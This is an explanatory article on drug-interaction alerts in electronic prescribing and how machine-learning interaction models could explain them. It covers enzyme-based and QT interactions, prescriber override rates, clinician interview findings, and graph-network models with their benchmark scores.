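# Explaining AI drug-interaction alerts to prescribers

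## Drug interactions, alerts and the kinds of explanation

A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the level or effect of another in the same patient. Electronic prescribing systems check for such pairs while a doctor enters an order and show an on-screen warning, called an interaction alert, when they find one. These alerts are a form of clinical decision support, which *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* (Marshall, 2026) defines as tools that bring together patient information, clinical knowledge and evidence at the point of care.

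The alerts have traditionally relied on databases that experts compile by hand. Researchers now also train interaction models, which are machine-learning systems that predict whether or how two drugs interact. Such a model can correctly flag a dangerous pair without giving a reason. Anyone who builds or buys an alert based on one has to decide what explanation to show with the warning, then find out whether it is true and whether it helps prescribers make better decisions.

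### Two ways for drugs to interact

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the other's concentration, often by changing how fast the body breaks it down. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, both drugs act on the same organ or process, and their effects add up or oppose each other, even if neither drug's concentration changes. For example, propranolol, a heart drug, works against the airway-opening effect of salbutamol, an asthma drug.

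In a drug interaction, the causing drug changes the level or effect of the affected drug. Pharmacologists have long called these the "perpetrator" and the "victim". The international guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024), uses "precipitant" and "object" instead.

Many pharmacokinetic interactions involve the cytochrome P450 (CYP) enzymes, a family that includes CYP3A4 and CYP2C9, is found mainly in the liver and gut, and breaks down many drugs. If the causing drug inhibits the enzyme, the affected drug leaves the body more slowly and builds up. If the causing drug induces the enzyme, the body makes more of it, and the level of the affected drug can fall too low to work. Regulators grade both effects by the area under the curve of blood concentration over time (AUC), which measures total exposure to a drug. Under the European Medicines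 Agency guideline, a strong CYP inhibitor raises the AUC of a sensitive test drug at least fivefold, and a strong inducer cuts it by 80% or more. The guideline does not grade pharmacodynamic interactions, which are outside its scope.

A common pharmacodynamic interaction involves the QT interval, the part of a heart tracing from the start of the ventricles' electrical activation to the end of their recovery. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which can lead to a dangerous and occasionally fatal heart rhythm. Two such drugs can add to each other's effect without either changing the other's blood level. Several anti-sickness drugs that hospitals routinely give after surgery lengthen the QT interval, so some doctors see QT alerts every day.

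The two types can also combine. In the interviews behind *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, a hospital doctor described a case that would make them stop and think. An older cancer patient with abnormal blood salt levels was on a very high dose of domperidone (another QT-prolonging drug) together with a CYP3A4 inhibitor. The inhibitor raises the level of domperidone, and the higher level affects the heart. A warning that mentions only the QT interval leaves out the inhibitor's effect on the domperidone level.

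### The example of simvastatin and itraconazole

Simvastatin is a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and patients often take it for years. Itraconazole treats fungal infections, usually for a limited course. A problem arises when a patient taking simvastatin also needs itraconazole.

The enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, and the liver removes so much of each dose on its first passage that less than 5% reaches the general circulation. Both facts are in the August 2023 revision of the US label for Zocor, the branded version (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*). Itraconazole is a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, so taking it with simvastatin lets far more of the statin reach the circulation.

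Neuvonen and colleagues (1998), in *Simvastatin but not pravastatin is very susceptible to interaction*, measured how much itraconazole raises simvastatin levels. In a crossover trial, ten healthy volunteers took itraconazole or a placebo for four days, with a single 40 mg dose of simvastatin on the fourth. Itraconazole raised the peak level and the AUC of both simvastatin and its active form, simvastatin acid, at least tenfold. By the broadest measure of simvastatin acid, the AUC rose 19-fold. An identical study with pravastatin, a statin that CYP enzymes barely metabolize, found only a slight rise that was not statistically significant. This contrast is the trial's best evidence that itraconazole acts by inhibiting CYP3A. Because they measured drug levels and not the enzyme itself, the researchers wrote that itraconazole "probably" acts this way.

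The patient risks muscle damage. Myopathy is muscle pain or weakness along with a steep rise in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from injured muscle. In its severe form, rhabdomyolysis, so much muscle breaks down that it can injure the kidneys and, rarely, kill the patient. According to the FDA label, the risk grows with the level of simvastatin in the blood. Myopathy was also more common at higher doses, affecting about 0.03% of trial patients on 20 mg a day, 0.08% on 40 mg and 0.61% on 80 mg. The label therefore rules out taking strong CYP3A4 inhibitors with simvastatin. If the patient needs one, the doctor should suspend the statin until the course ends. Despite such warnings, Medsafe (2014), the New Zealand regulator, was still receiving reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis in patients who took simvastatin with interacting medicines.

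Other drugs interact with simvastatin in different ways. Rifampicin, an antibiotic, induces CYP3A4, and *A Drug Safety Briefing (II) in Transplantation* lists loss of simvastatin's effect as the result, which leaves the patient's cholesterol untreated but does not endanger the muscles. Fibrates, another class of lipid-lowering drug, can cause myopathy by themselves, and *The potential for drug interactions with statin therapy in Ireland* (2012) classes their interaction with statins as pharmacodynamic. The FDA label supports this for fenofibrate, which slightly lowered the AUC of simvastatin in testing yet carries a warning of added muscle risk. Gemfibrozil, also a fibrate, can cause myopathy alone and also nearly tripled the AUC of simvastatin acid. An alert that reads "increased risk of myopathy" would be correct for itraconazole, fenofibrate and gemfibrozil, but would not show that the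 cause differs for each.

### From the order to the override

Suppose a doctor orders itraconazole for a patient whose record lists simvastatin. The software compares the new drug with everything on the medication list, finds the pair in its database, looks up its severity grade and interrupts the order with a message. The message typically names the interaction and the possible harm, and often recommends monitoring, a change of dose or stopping one of the drugs. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or continue despite the alert, which is called an override.

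How often doctors continue with an order after an alert depends partly on how hard the software makes it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, in a hospital with three levels of prescription alert, mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the orders concerned, warnings 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. The alerts covered doses, quantities and indications, among other problems, and the hospital assigned different problems to different levels, so the levels alone may not explain the whole gap. Still, a high acceptance rate can reflect software that blocks orders as much as messages that persuade doctors.

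Alerts are usually curated, meaning that a pharmacist or other expert has entered the drug pair in a database and recorded the mechanism, severity and advice. One such database is Cerner Multum, a commercial product that several prescribing systems use. A curated alert can be vague, out of date or badly worded, but someone has recorded a reason for it. A predicted alert comes from an interaction model, which may output the probability that two drugs interact or the most likely type of interaction, and no human has written an explanation for that pair.

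A system for hospital pharmacists illustrates the difference, though it reviews whole prescriptions and does not predict interactions between pairs of drugs. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, published in September 2026, describes how the system applies both written rules and a learned model to every order. A prescription that breaks a rule gets a risk of 1, and the pharmacist can see which rule it broke. For all other prescriptions, the model estimates the chance that a pharmacist would need to intervene, and the record for any resulting alert contains that number instead of a rule.

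Learned models have also been used in live prescribing elsewhere. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, a commercial system that looks for prescriptions that do not fit the patient or the usual pattern. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and the alerts were five times more clinically relevant. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a second system, MedGuard, screened 438,596 prescriptions and raised alerts on 2.28% of them. Doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts.

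These figures are much better than those for interaction alerts, but they concern other errors. MedGuard flags a drug that does not match any recorded diagnosis, and a doctor can resolve the alert by adding the missing diagnosis without changing the drug. MedAware's alerts covered unusual doses, overlapping drugs, mismatched diagnoses and irregularities over time. Neither description includes a model that predicts new interactions between two drugs. A scoping review of February 2026, *Machine learning for medication error detection*, found several early clinical integrations of models for prescribing errors, mostly studied at a single centre and seldom validated at another. Learned prescribing alerts are therefore in use, but the published deployments offer little direct experience of alerts from interaction models, and the doctor who orders itraconazole today most likely sees a curated message.

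### How often prescribers override, and why

The classic count, from 2006, by Isaac, Weingart and colleagues, covered 3.5 million electronic prescriptions by 2,872 clinicians in community practices in three US states. Harvard Gazette's *Clinicians override most medication safety alerts* reports that the prescriptions set off 233,537 alerts, about one for every 15 orders. Interactions accounted for 98.6% of the alerts, and clinicians overrode more than 90% of the interaction alerts. *Doctors override most e-Rx safety alerts* (O'Reilly, 2009) reproduces figures showing that severity made little difference, with clinicians overriding 89.6% of high-severity alerts and 92.9% of low-severity ones. One reason may be that the high-severity grade had lost its meaning, since 143,943 of the roughly 230,000 interaction alerts carried it.

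Newer override rates are no lower. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that providers overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds that a hospital record system showed them in 2023. Pharmacists saw more of these alerts than any other group. For interaction alerts alone, the 2025 review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites an earlier study with a median override rate of 87% and a range of 49% to 96% across health systems. These figures differ too much in what they include to show a trend.

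Weingart told O'Reilly that too many of the alerts had no bearing on the patient at hand, and did not blame such rates on negligence. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists judged alerts one at a time and found that most were correct in content but many were still irrelevant to the patient. Clinicians in the interview study said they dismissed alerts because the patient had taken the combination for years without trouble, the dose was low, or the ward was already monitoring the heart. In the 2006 data, clinicians were also less likely to accept an alert for a drug that the patient had taken before.

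Doctors sometimes override an alert after following its advice. For example, a doctor may tell a patient to stop simvastatin until a course of itraconazole ends, as the FDA label recommends. If simvastatin stays on the medication list, the alert still fires. The doctor continues with the order, and the log records the same override as it would for a doctor who never read the alert. Override rates therefore don't show whether overrides were appropriate. Judging that requires reviewing the patient, the drugs actually taken and the doctor's plan.

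The harm from irrelevant alerts builds up. Clinicians who dismiss them all day start to dismiss alerts by habit, including the few that matter. This is called alert fatigue, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes it as a form of automatism. A better explanation might help a tired prescriber recognise the alert that deserves attention, but it also adds text to a screen that several interviewees already found too wordy to skim.

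### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each input of a model by its contribution to the output; SHAP is a common method. Suppose a model's inputs are the enzymes that each drug uses or blocks. For simvastatin with itraconazole, feature attribution might give a high score to "itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4", which a prescriber could use. If the inputs are fragments of chemical structure, few prescribers could interpret the scores.

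A structural highlight uses attribution scores to colour the parts of a molecular drawing on which the model supposedly relied, much as a saliency map does for a medical image. For itraconazole, the colour might fall on the triazole rings, one of which can bind to the iron at the centre of the enzyme. A medicinal chemist may recognise at once why that matters. But the picture doesn't show the enzyme, the rise in statin level or the muscle damage, so viewers have to fill these in from their own knowledge.

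A mechanism explanation states the biological cause of an interaction. For example, itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4, so simvastatin builds up and can damage muscle. A pharmacist can check this claim against trials and drug labels without access to the model. But the claim describes the biology, so it may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its warning. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a clinician. The CYP3A4 explanation is plausible and true, but it would be unfaithful if the model had based its warning on something else.

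The fourth kind of explanation is supporting evidence or patient context. Evidence might be the tenfold rise in the volunteer trial, or the label's instruction to suspend the statin. Context means the facts that make a particular patient more or less likely to come to harm. The simvastatin label's risk factors include age of 65 or over, poor kidney function, an untreated underactive thyroid and a high dose. The clinicians in the interview study complained that alerts explained mechanism and severity poorly. They also wanted the alert screen to show the patient's history and test results, and some indication of how likely harm was. One community pharmacist wanted to know whether a "major" interaction harms one patient in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

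## What a prescriber can do with the mechanism

Knowing why two drugs interact helps a doctor decide what to order instead. If a patient needs itraconazole, a statin that barely depends on CYP3A4, such as pravastatin, avoids most of the interaction. For some infections, the doctor could instead replace itraconazole with terbinafine, which has little effect on CYP3A4. But terbinafine strongly inhibits another enzyme, CYP2D6, so it could cause a new interaction in a patient who takes metoprolol, a heart drug that CYP2D6 breaks down.

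Pravastatin is a poorer choice if the other drug is gemfibrozil, because fibrates can damage muscle on their own. If both drugs prolong the QT interval, the doctor needs to replace one with a drug that doesn't, regardless of which enzyme clears the substitute. A GP interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* said it would be most frustrating to try the anti-sickness drugs prochlorperazine or metoclopramide and get the alert again.

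Inhibiting an enzyme can also weaken a drug. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, is inactive until enzymes, chiefly CYP2C19, convert it. Omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, inhibits CYP2C19 and so leaves the patient with less protection against clots. A doctor who lowered the clopidogrel dose by analogy with simvastatin would reduce that protection further.

### When spacing the doses helps

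Taking two drugs a few hours apart can help if one stops the gut from absorbing the other. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of tyrosine kinase inhibitors, which treat chronic myeloid leukaemia. The body absorbs some of these drugs poorly when the stomach is less acidic. A patient who needs an antacid or an H2 blocker (a milder acid reducer) may be able to take the cancer drug two hours before it. Spacing the doses works less well with proton pump inhibitors such as omeprazole, because they suppress acid for a day or more.

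Taking simvastatin and itraconazole at different times of day does not prevent the interaction. Itraconazole stays in the body between doses, so CYP3A4 is still inhibited when the patient takes the statin in the evening.

The mechanism also shows which members of a drug class an alert should cover. According to Hochheiser and colleagues, proton pump inhibitors hardly change the levels of the kinase inhibitors imatinib and ponatinib. Esomeprazole cut the AUC of another kinase inhibitor, nilotinib, by 34%, although a retrospective study found no difference in how patients' leukaemia responded. The labels for bosutinib and dasatinib advise against the combination. An alert for the whole class would interrupt doctors needlessly whenever they ordered imatinib.

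### How long the risk lasts

After a doctor stops the drug causing an interaction, the risk can last for hours or weeks. A reversible inhibitor attaches to the enzyme and comes off again, so the enzyme recovers as the inhibitor leaves the body, which can be slow. Itraconazole can take one to two weeks to clear after a long course, and its US label extends the warning against simvastatin to two weeks after treatment. The simvastatin label says only to suspend the statin during itraconazole treatment, so a doctor who relied on that label alone could restart simvastatin too early.

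An irreversible inhibitor disables the enzyme molecules it binds. CYP3A4 converts the antibiotic clarithromycin into a product that disables the enzyme in this way. Clarithromycin leaves the blood quickly, but the body takes days to replace the lost CYP3A4. Suppose the drug has cut working CYP3A4 to 10% of normal, and half of the shortfall disappears every 36 hours. Three days after the drug has gone, the enzyme would be back to about 78% of normal, and after six days to about 94%. The inhibition also takes time to build up, because each dose disables more enzyme. A patient who feels well on the first day of clarithromycin may therefore still develop problems later in the week.

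When two drugs both prolong the QT interval, the added risk fades as either drug leaves the body, unless something else, such as low potassium, is also lengthening the interval. The decline in risk does not depend on an enzyme recovering.

The mechanism also determines what to monitor. When an inhibitor raises the level of another drug, the doctor watches for signs of too much of that drug, such as muscle pain with simvastatin or slower clotting with the blood thinner warfarin. For a QT interaction, the useful tests are an ECG and blood levels of potassium and magnesium. One of the Australian hospital doctors wanted QT alerts to list these tests.

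### Calculating the size of an interaction

An inhibitor can be dangerous with one drug and almost harmless with another, even if it blocks the same enzyme to the same extent. For reversible inhibition, pharmacologists can estimate the difference with a short formula:

exposure ratio = 1 / (fm / (1 + I/Ki) + 1 − fm)

- **Exposure ratio** is the AUC of the affected drug with the inhibitor, divided by its AUC without it.
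- **fm** is the fraction of the affected drug's clearance that normally goes through the inhibited enzyme, from 0 to 1.
- **I** is the concentration of the inhibitor at the enzyme.
- **Ki** is the inhibition constant, which measures potency. When I equals Ki, the enzyme clears the drug at half its normal rate, so a lower Ki means a more potent inhibitor.

The formula adds up the drug's clearance by each route. If normal total clearance is 1, the inhibited enzyme normally contributes a share of fm, and the inhibitor divides that share by 1 + I/Ki. The other routes still contribute 1 − fm. The sum is the remaining clearance. Exposure is inversely proportional to clearance, so the exposure ratio is 1 divided by that sum.

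An inhibitor with I/Ki = 9 slows the enzyme to a tenth of its normal rate. If the affected drug depends on the enzyme for 90% of its clearance (fm = 0.9), the remaining clearance is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of normal, and exposure rises about 5.3-fold. If the drug depends on the enzyme for only 30% (fm = 0.3), the remaining clearance is 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73 of normal, and exposure rises about 1.4-fold. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of inhibitor. All the inputs are illustrative and do not describe particular drugs.

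| I/Ki | Exposure ratio if fm = 0.9 | Exposure ratio if fm = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Enzyme fully blocked | 10 | 1.4 |

Halving the inhibitor's concentration from I/Ki = 9 to 4.5 still leaves the first drug at almost four times its normal exposure, so a lower dose of the inhibitor may not make the pair safe. The second drug's exposure can never exceed about 1.4 times normal, because its other routes of clearance still work. A statement such as "itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4" is therefore not enough for a prescriber, who also needs to know how much the affected drug depends on CYP3A4.

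A prescriber can also use the ratio to judge whether a lower dose of the affected drug is practical. Dividing the dose by the ratio would, on average, restore the original exposure. In the volunteer trial, itraconazole raised one measure of simvastatin acid 19-fold, so a 40 mg dose would have to be cut to about 2 mg. No tablet is that small, and the right amount would differ between patients. Dose limits work better for weaker interactions. For example, the US label allows up to 20 mg of simvastatin a day with the heart drug amiodarone.

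The formula assumes a constant concentration of one reversible inhibitor, so it does not cover clarithromycin's gradual destruction of the enzyme, enzyme induction or added QT effects. It also leaves out the CYP3A4 in the gut wall, which normally breaks down part of each simvastatin dose before it reaches the liver. I is difficult to measure inside the liver, and fm varies between people. Someone born without working CYP2D6 has an fm of zero for that enzyme, so inhibiting it cannot raise their drug levels further. The ratio also does not measure harm, since a 1.4-fold rise can matter for a drug whose safe and toxic doses are close together, while a fivefold rise in another drug may be harmless.

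### What experts want in an alert

Expert panels have generally wanted alerts to include the mechanism. In 2015 Payne and colleagues published the recommendations of a 24-member group of clinicians, software vendors and design specialists. Malone, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Clinical Decision Support Conference Series*, describe how the group worked. Its members met monthly online, reviewed the available research, and revised their answers until no one had substantive comments left. They settled on seven components for an alert:

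- the drugs involved
- the seriousness of the interaction
- its clinical consequences
- its mechanism, when known
- factors that change the risk
- recommended actions
- the evidence

The group included the mechanism because it helps the clinician understand the problem and find alternative drugs. A separate panel of 20 experts on the content of interaction databases also included it, adding that it may help in judging a patient's risk.

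But the same group drew a shorter list from research on safety warnings in general. That list includes a word signalling how serious the danger is, the hazard, what to do about it, and what may happen otherwise, but not the mechanism. To avoid overloading clinicians, the group wanted only the most critical information on the first screen, with the rest available on demand. It left open which components belong on that screen and called for formal testing, so its recommendations are informed opinion until experiments on alert designs show whether they work.

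Hochheiser and colleagues later built on this work, using 14 example interactions to decide what every interaction record should contain. Each record must give the mechanism, if known, in wording that helps a clinician choose what to do. It must also put the drug pair in a broad category such as "avoid" or "monitor", but specific recommended actions are optional.

Two of their observations show that knowing the mechanism is not always necessary or sufficient. One of the 14 interactions, between warfarin and the cancer drugs ifosfamide and etoposide, has no well-established mechanism, but a doctor can still check the patient's clotting more often. They also note that many drug labels report interactions based on pharmacology alone, such as a change in drug levels, without naming any harm. This makes it very hard for clinicians to judge the risk.

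### What prescribers ask for

*Clinician Perceptions of Timing and Presentation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Humphrey, Mirica and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2015 study in which researchers watched 14 clinicians at a US children's hospital order drugs for simulated patients. The clinicians were three trainees, four attending physicians (fully qualified doctors), four cardiologists and three neurologists. They worked through six cases while thinking aloud, then answered questions.

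Some participants did not know about interactions between drugs they often prescribed. Eight of the ten who answered said they were not comfortable with the effects of combining sertraline, an antidepressant, with linezolid, an antibiotic, although they frequently prescribed the drugs separately. Participants wanted alerts to give the interaction's type, severity and likelihood, along with alternative drugs and any tests to order. One attending physician suggested a table showing the interaction, the reason for it and the alternatives.

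Prescribers who asked for an explanation sometimes wanted to know an interaction's severity or consequences rather than its biological cause, so a sentence about enzymes would not have answered their questions. A neurologist wanted to know the "nature of the interaction" in order to tell a minor one from a serious one. Another attending physician asked what the risk was, for example serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin activity) or kidney failure.

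The Australian interviews also support this. Researchers showed 20 clinicians the 20 most frequent interaction alerts at a teaching hospital and asked how relevant each one was and what they would do. Participants complained about unclear mechanisms and missing patient data, and most said that recommended alternatives would make the alerts more useful. One community pharmacist complained that the advice was identical for every QT-prolonging drug and wanted details about the two drugs involved. More than 80% of the alerts concerned QT prolongation or drug-induced movement problems, so the interviews provide less evidence about enzyme inhibition.

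Alissa Russ-Jara and colleagues interviewed clinicians about real cases in which they had noticed a possible drug interaction and acted to protect the patient. The researchers identified 19 cues that these clinicians relied on. Regenstrief Institute's summary, *Knowing how clinicians make real-world decisions about drug-drug interactions can improve patient* (2024), names some of them, including the severity and type of harm, how long the patient would be exposed, conditions that raise the risk, the patient's need for the drugs, and what makes another drug safer. It does not list mechanism, but mechanism bears on several of the cues. For example, a clinician judging whether another drug is safer may need to know which enzyme clears it. The study covered only cases in which someone spotted the problem, so it offers little evidence about what clinicians lacked when they missed an interaction.

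Two recent interview studies covered AI advice specifically, but neither tested interaction alerts. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI to Support*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in England, most of them GPs, about a planned tool for choosing treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. The GPs considered a patient who needed an antidepressant that would not interact with her other medicines. Participants said they would need to see the rationale for a recommendation so that an experienced clinician could make the final decision. They also said the tool would have to save time and fit into existing systems. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so they were mostly predicting how they would react.

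Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about a model that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The explanations were ranked vital signs, which are feature attributions rather than mechanisms. Participants valued the explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases and when they could act on them. Two explanation methods sometimes gave different reasons for the same alert, but this did not greatly concern participants as long as the alert was accurate. A wrong reason could matter more in a drug-interaction alert, because it could lead a doctor to choose the wrong substitute.

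### Is the mechanism what prescribers lack?

The best evidence that the mechanism is useful to prescribers comes from gaps in their knowledge. In a simulation by Nishimura, Shirts and colleagues, 75% of 52 physicians were unfamiliar with the effect of CYP2C19 gene variants on clopidogrel. After seeing an alert about it, 92% agreed that such alerts were useful and only 4% said they would override it. However, the alert concerned a drug-gene interaction, not a drug-drug one, and what physicians say about usefulness is weak evidence of what they will do.

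For the alerts that doctors see every day, the missing information is more often about the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, from 2022, covers 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. It attributes false alarms to missing patient information, such as the measured QT interval, and to software that looked for interacting drugs over too long a period. Of the alerts, 49.8% concerned two types of anticoagulant (drugs that prevent clots) ordered for the same patient. Most doctors already know that taking two anticoagulants together increases bleeding, but they need to know whether the patient will take both at once or is switching from one to the other.

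In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) set out to fix this poor fit by using alert rules that draw on the patient's electronic record. Prescribers surveyed in *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design of Medication-Related* wanted most alerts removed and the rest worded more concisely. Explaining the mechanism in more detail would not reduce the number of alerts and would make their text longer.

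An invented case from Hochheiser and colleagues shows how the two needs fit together. A physician wants to give amiodarone to a patient who takes simvastatin, and she already knows that the combination can cause rhabdomyolysis. She asks about the patient's risk factors, a different statin, alternatives to amiodarone and the evidence. She does not ask about the mechanism, but whoever writes the advice needs it to pick a suitable statin. If her patient cannot tolerate the suggested statin, she needs to know the mechanism herself to choose another.

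An alert could therefore start with the harm, the patient's risk and the recommended action, then give the mechanism in one short sentence and link to more detail. Even with clear advice, a prescriber may want to consult someone else. In the US simulation, a cardiologist who saw an alert suggesting a lower dose of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine still planned to speak to a pharmacist before placing the order.

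Pharmacists may want more of that detail than doctors do, but the evidence is limited. The Australian interviews included only four to six people in each group. Community pharmacists were the most likely to look for further information before acting, GPs were the most likely to follow the advice, and hospital pharmacists overrode the most alerts. Malone and colleagues report that the experts wanted only the presentation to vary by profession, not the general content.

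Seniority is not a reliable guide either. A GP recalled that alerts had been valuable to a junior doctor who charted what others told them to. A senior intensive-care nurse told Rahman and colleagues that junior staff need explanations more, although only two of the 14 participants mentioned experience. In the US simulation, however, one cardiologist said they were new to the work and probably would not have known about the interactions. An experienced specialist can be just as unfamiliar with a drug from another field. The experts in the conference series knew of no evidence that hospitals could safely switch off interaction alerts for specialists.

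## What interaction models output and what their highlights show

Many interaction models take the chemical structures of two drugs as input, with no information about enzymes, doses or patients. Developers train them on pairs that databases already list as interacting. This approach is attractive because every new drug has a chemical structure, even before anyone has studied its interactions. But any explanation drawn from such a model has to start from atoms and bonds.

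### From two molecules to a probability

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string. The review *Drug–drug interaction prediction* describes how SSI-DDI, a 2021 model, uses standard chemistry software to turn that text into a graph, with a point for each atom and a line for each bond. Each atom starts with a vector, a list of numbers encoding properties such as its element.

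A graph neural network then updates each atom's vector in rounds, each time adding information from the atoms bonded to that atom. After one round the vector describes the atom and its immediate neighbours, and after three it describes everything within three bonds. Researchers treat each such group of atoms as a substructure of the drug.

Shi, Yu and Nyamabo, in *SSI–DDI*, assumed that interactions arise between substructures rather than whole molecules. In their model, the number of rounds fixes the size of each patch. Nyamabo, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction with Learnable Size-Adaptive Molecular Substructures*, introduced GMPNN-CS, a model in which patch size can vary. Every bond gets a learned gate between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the gates along a path. If three bonds in a row have gates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the atom at the far end gets a weight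 of only 0.081, so the patch effectively stops before it. DSN-DDI, from 2023, also passes information between the two molecules while it builds the patches, so the vectors for simvastatin depend on which drug accompanies it.

GMPNN-CS then compares every substructure of one drug with every substructure of the other and adds up the results:

probability = σ(sum over all i and j of aij × sij)

- **sij** is the interaction score for substructure i of one drug and substructure j of the other. It can be negative. The model learns a separate way of calculating it for each type of interaction.
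- **aij** is the attention weight, a learned number that sets how much this pair of substructures counts.
- **σ** is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5.

Suppose drug A has three chemical groups, and drug B is small enough to treat as one. All the numbers below are invented.

| Group in drug A | Attention weight | Interaction score with drug B | Contribution |
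|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Group 2 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 2.85 |
| Group 3 | 0.1 | −8.6 | −0.86 |

The contributions add up to 2.44, and the sigmoid turns that into a probability of 0.92. Group 1 has the largest attention weight, but group 2 contributes more than six times as much to the total.

Newer models keep much of this design. The model in *Towards Interpretable Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (2025) puts the substructures of both drugs into one graph, with one network for the links within each drug and another for the links between the two drugs. Attention weights then set how much each substructure counts. In *Multi-view knowledge-guided flow subgraphs with substructure initialization for explainable DDI prediction*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add biological facts by combining molecular structure with Hetionet, a network of about 2.25 million links between drugs,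 genes, diseases and other biomedical entities. Their model, MKGFlow-DDI, did worse when they removed either the substructures or part of Hetionet.

### Yes, no or a type of effect

The simplest output is whether two drugs interact. The database DrugBank sorts interactions into 86 types, but *MEGH-DDI* merges them into a single "yes" and counts any probability of 0.5 or more as an interaction. It samples its "no" examples from pairs with no recorded interaction, some of which may interact without anyone having noticed.

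A probability score of 0.92 reflects how strongly the model favours "yes". It does not mean that 92% of patients will be harmed, or that the harm will be serious.

Other models predict the type of effect. *ExDDI*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, explains how Deng and colleagues produced one widely cited set of types in 2020. Deng's team used language-processing software to break DrugBank's sentences into four parts (drug A, drug B, a "mechanism" and an action), then grouped the results into 65 types. The "mechanism" is only the thing that changes, such as metabolism, serum concentration or therapeutic effect, and the action is an increase or a decrease.

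Sun and colleagues give the example of abemaciclib, a breast cancer drug, taken with apalutamide, a prostate cancer drug. The effect type is "serum concentration decreased". The cause, which they take from a second database, DDInter, is that apalutamide strongly induces CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down abemaciclib. A model could predict the effect type correctly every time without representing CYP3A4 at all.

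Interactions with the same effect type can also need different responses. "Serum concentration decreased" describes both simvastatin with rifampicin and some leukaemia drugs with an antacid, but spacing the doses helps only with the antacid.

Some DrugBank interaction types come closer to naming a cause. *Benchmarking drug-drug interaction prediction methods* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists "metabolism can be decreased", which points towards enzyme inhibition without naming the enzyme, and "may decrease the excretion rate". But it also lists "serum concentration can be increased" and "the risk or severity of adverse effects can be increased". The types about metabolism, concentration and adverse effects are all true of simvastatin with itraconazole, but each pair in this dataset has only one type. A model can therefore be marked wrong for an answer that a pharmacist would accept.

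Giving a model enzyme data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Deng and colleagues also built DDIMDL, a model that uses each drug's substructures, targets, enzymes and pathways. According to the review, they first converted each of these lists into similarities between drugs. For example, if two drugs have four enzymes between them and share two, their enzyme similarity is 0.5. The network receives these similarities instead of the enzyme names. A feature attribution for DDIMDL could show that itraconazole's similarity to another drug mattered, but someone would still have to work out that the similarity came from CYP3A4.

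### New pairs and new drugs

An unseen-pair test leaves some drug combinations out of the training data but includes each drug in other combinations. The model might train on itraconazole with atorvastatin and on clarithromycin with simvastatin, then be tested on itraconazole with simvastatin. It can do well by learning that itraconazole tends to raise the levels of other drugs. In an unseen-drug test, one or both drugs are absent from the training data, as a newly approved medicine would be.

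Researchers often report results as a macro F1 score. For each interaction type, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found. Macro F1 is the average over all types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

Xu and colleagues ran all three versions of the test on DrugBank. MKGFlow-DDI scored 93.37 on unseen pairs, 73.36 when one drug was new and 64.94 when both were. The nine older models they compared it with averaged 81.83 on unseen pairs and 61.53 when one drug was new.

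The fall is much larger if the new drugs are also chemically unlike the old ones. Drugs from the same era tend to resemble each other, like the many ACE inhibitors (blood pressure drugs) of the 1990s, so a random split often leaves a close relative of each "new" drug in the training data. Shen and colleagues grouped similar drugs and kept each group entirely in or out of the training set. Of the eight splitting methods they compared, this one agreed best with real approval dates. The table gives macro F1 for four of their ten models. SSI-DDI uses only molecular structure, EmerGNN adds a biomedical network, and TextDDI and DDI-GPT apply language models to written descriptions of the drugs.

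| Model | One new drug, random split | Two new drugs, random split | One new drug, dissimilar | Two new drugs, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI-DDI | 50.5 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| EmerGNN | 56.9 | 22.5 | 34.0 | 3.1 |
| TextDDI | 56.8 | 18.2 | 36.7 | 10.9 |
| DDI-GPT | 57.3 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 11.6 |

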